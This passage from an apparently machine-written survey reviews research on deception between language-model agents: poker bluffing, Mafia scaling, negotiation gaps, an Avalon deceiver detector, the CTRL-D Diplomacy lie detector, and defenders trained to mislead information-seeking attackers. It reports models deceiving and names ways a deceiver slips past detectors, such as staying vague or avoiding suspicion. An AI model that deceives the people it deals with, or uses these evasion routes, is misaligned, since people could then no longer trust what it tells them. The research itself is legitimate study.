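Agents with notes followed a standard cautious style less often than agents without notes, in about 67% of their opening decisions compared with 79%. Agents with notes also bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold. They did this in 18% of hands when they had the strategy guide and 12% when they didn't. Lin and Hou found no such bluffs among agents without notes.

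However, only 55% of the 56 descriptions of opponents that Lin and Hou checked were accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more from the average. All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find. An agent that abandons cautious play because of an inaccurate model of its opponent takes the risk that the safe-exploitation methods described earlier are meant to control.

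### Stronger models against weaker ones

Most of these experiments give every role to the same model, so they can't show what happens as the gap between deceiver and victim grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that models with more general ability play both sides of Mafia better, and that detection improves faster than deception. A given detector should still lose more often as its opponents get stronger. But general ability doesn't reliably predict how a particular pair will fare, as Claude Sonnet 4's poor results in the smaller version of Mafia show.

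Bargaining experiments pair unequal models more often. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models negotiated lower prices as buyers and higher profits as sellers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro took 54% of the available gains as the buyer against GPT-5.2 and 57% as the seller. These results show that one model bargains better than another, but not that it deceives.

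An agent can bargain better than another without having a better model of its opponent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some language-model agents what the other side wanted. These agents represented the preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. A language model can describe its opponent correctly without using that description to choose its moves, whereas a DoM(1) agent uses its model of the opponent whenever it evaluates a move.

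Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether the losing side notices. Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel markets, one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

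The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The ℵ-mechanism's reward check would have had trouble here too, because it needs an estimate of what the player should have earned. A seller who doesn't know that a bicycle could fetch $65 has no reason to object to $38. Anthropic surveyed the people but not their agents, so it is unknown whether Haiku noticed that it was losing. Anthropic also didn't measure deception, and Opus may have gained just by opening with better prices. Opus first asked $60 for a ruby that Haiku offered at $40, and sold it for $65, while Haiku got $35.

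### Training a detector on tactics and beliefs

*AVCORP* collects 250 Avalon games and attempts to train a small model to catch the deceivers in them. Each game has three good players and two evil ones. One of the good players is an investigator, who explains after each round whom it suspects and why.

The researchers labelled the other players' statements with 37 tactics drawn from theories of communication. They arranged the tactics in a grid by how the speaker treats information (open, selective, careless about the truth or knowingly false) and what the speaker wants (to cooperate, defend themselves, gain an advantage or undermine someone). The grid therefore covers deception without lies, such as cherry-picking facts or using a true statement to misdirect.

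The investigator writes two explanations of the evidence for each other player, one assuming the player is good and one assuming the player is evil. It then rates its suspicion on a five-point scale and records what it thinks the player believes. It also considers what the player wants it to believe, but only if the player is a strong suspect.

This last rule guards against over-mentalising by keeping the investigator from looking for elaborate plots behind everything it hears. But a skilled deceiver could exploit the rule, because a player who avoids strong suspicion also avoids the deeper analysis that might expose them.

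The investigator had named both evil players in its written reasoning by the end of 93% of games, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The missions alone were enough to identify them in only 12 of the 250 games. But the 93% doesn't measure unaided detection, because a language-model judge that knew the roles chose each round's reasoning from two versions, written by methods that didn't see the roles. When both versions met its other criteria, the judge picked the one closer to the right answer.

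The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 225 games. It first learned to imitate the investigator's reasoning, then practised with rewards for correct suspicions and verdicts. These are the results on the other 25 games:

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two evil players |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
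| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |

A small trained model performed about as well as a much larger one, although 25 games are too few to distinguish detectors whose scores differ by only two or three.

The trained detector was less successful with people. In 20 games between human players, the best version from the table named both evil players and no one else in 35% of games. Untrained Qwen3-8B did so in 20% with the same prompt and 40% with a different one. Training did improve the round-by-round verdicts, mainly because the detector found more of the evil players. The best version scored 0.58 and the untrained model 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed deceivers and false accusations.

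The games' design may explain part of this difference. The researchers fixed the roles and mission results, and then language models wrote nearly all the dialogue. In the grid, 28 of the 37 tactics belong to only one side, so identifying a speaker's tactic is usually enough to identify their role. Human deceivers, however, can share evidence and reason honestly for several rounds to win trust.

Every game in the collection also has exactly two evil players, so the results can't show how often the detector would accuse someone in a group with no deceivers. That rate would matter most to a player who doesn't know what type of opponent it faces.

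### Checking whether an offer is too good to be true

A listener can also judge a proposal by its likely consequences. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players often promise to support each other and then attack.

Their method, CTRL-D, translates a message into the moves that the sender requests and promises. It then uses part of Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how good different combinations of moves would be for each player. Let $a_i$ be the listener's original plan and $\hat a_i$ the move the sender requests. Let $\hat a_j$ be the move the sender promises and $a_j$ the one it might make instead. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

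$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait} &= u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)\\
\text{Switch} &= u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)\\
\text{Edge} &= u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the expected future rewards of the listener and the sender. Bait is what the listener gains by agreeing if the sender keeps its promise. Switch is what the listener loses if it agrees and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what a treacherous sender gains from the listener's agreement.

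For example, suppose the sender promises to keep its army away from the border if the listener moves its own army elsewhere. If the sender stays away, the listener expects 8 by agreeing and 5 by staying put. If the listener agrees and the sender attacks, the listener gets 2. An attacking sender gets 9 if the listener has moved its army and 6 if it hasn't. Bait is then 3, so the offer is attractive; Switch is 6, so trusting it is dangerous; and Edge is 3, so the sender has a reason to cheat.

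A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message to predict whether it is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, who had marked 80 as lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, given the messages and Cicero's predictions of the senders' moves, flagged 45.5% of the messages and caught 55% of the lies. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, little better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model might do better.

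CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no concrete proposal that it could evaluate. A liar could therefore avoid detection by staying vague or by lying about something other than moves. CTRL-D raised its one false alarm when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise, because CTRL-D can only estimate the temptation to cheat. In a larger set of games, which included some players controlled by Cicero, reviewers judged 73% of the flagged messages deceptive.

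The method doesn't require information about the sender's type or depth of reasoning, but like LAFF it does require information about what each player stands to gain. Cicero provides an estimate of these gains for Diplomacy, but the receiver in the ultimatum game has no such source.

### Deceiving the deceiver

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a defender to mislead people or programs that try to extract confidential information. In their test, the defender knows an employee's division, department and team. The attacker may already know some of this, such as the division, and asks questions to find out the rest. Both know the company's structure, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker already knows about the employee.

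The defender wins if the attacker ends the conversation believing a false answer and having learned no new facts. The attacker keeps a trust score, which falls when it notices contradictions or evasions, and leaves when the score reaches zero. A lie therefore fails if it conflicts with something the attacker already knows.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 225 scenarios and tested it on 75 others, with two conversations in each. Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker. The defenders fooled it at these rates:

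| Defender | Attacker already knows something | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to refuse | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 26.7% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, told to consider the attacker's beliefs | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to fool the attacker | 34.4% | 46.7% |
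| Qwen3-14B, trained to estimate the attacker's knowledge | 40.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained to do both | 42.4% | 51.3% |

Training a defender only to estimate what the attacker knew also made it much better at fooling the attacker, and training it only to fool the attacker raised the accuracy of its estimates from 36% to 49%. In a separate test, telling the untrained Qwen3-14B defender what the attacker knew raised its success in the harder scenarios from 17% to 59%. The same change raised Gemini 3 Pro's success across all scenarios from 59% to 99%. A DoM(1) deceiver in the formal models starts with this information about its victim, so those models may overstate how easily a real deceiver can control what its victim believes.

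Defenders also deceived the attackers, and in this test stronger attackers were no better at resisting deception. The untrained Qwen3-14B defender, a smaller model, fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 36% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 51%.

Warning the attacker about likely tricks, or telling it to bluff about what it knew, had mixed effects. In the harder scenarios, doing both cut Gemini 3 Pro's success from 34% to 21% but raised that of the defender trained only to fool attackers from 34% to 46%. The attacker's ability to check answers mattered more. In early experiments without a shared list of possible answers, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time because it could invent answers the attacker could not verify.

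The success rates measure how often each defender fools the attacker, not how well it protects the secret. A defender that always refuses scores almost zero, even though it may reveal nothing. Xiao and colleagues prefer deception because an attacker that recognises a refusal may come back with a better attack. To compare deception with refusal, they would need to measure how much information each leaks over repeated attempts.

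Xiao and colleagues also assume that everyone who talks to the defender is hostile. They suggest that a separate program could first identify attackers and activate the defender only against them. That program would have to classify speakers of unknown type, a problem their test leaves out. If it mistook an honest colleague for an attacker, the defender could do more harm than an ordinary refusal, because the colleague would act on a convincing false answer but would know to ask elsewhere after a refusal.
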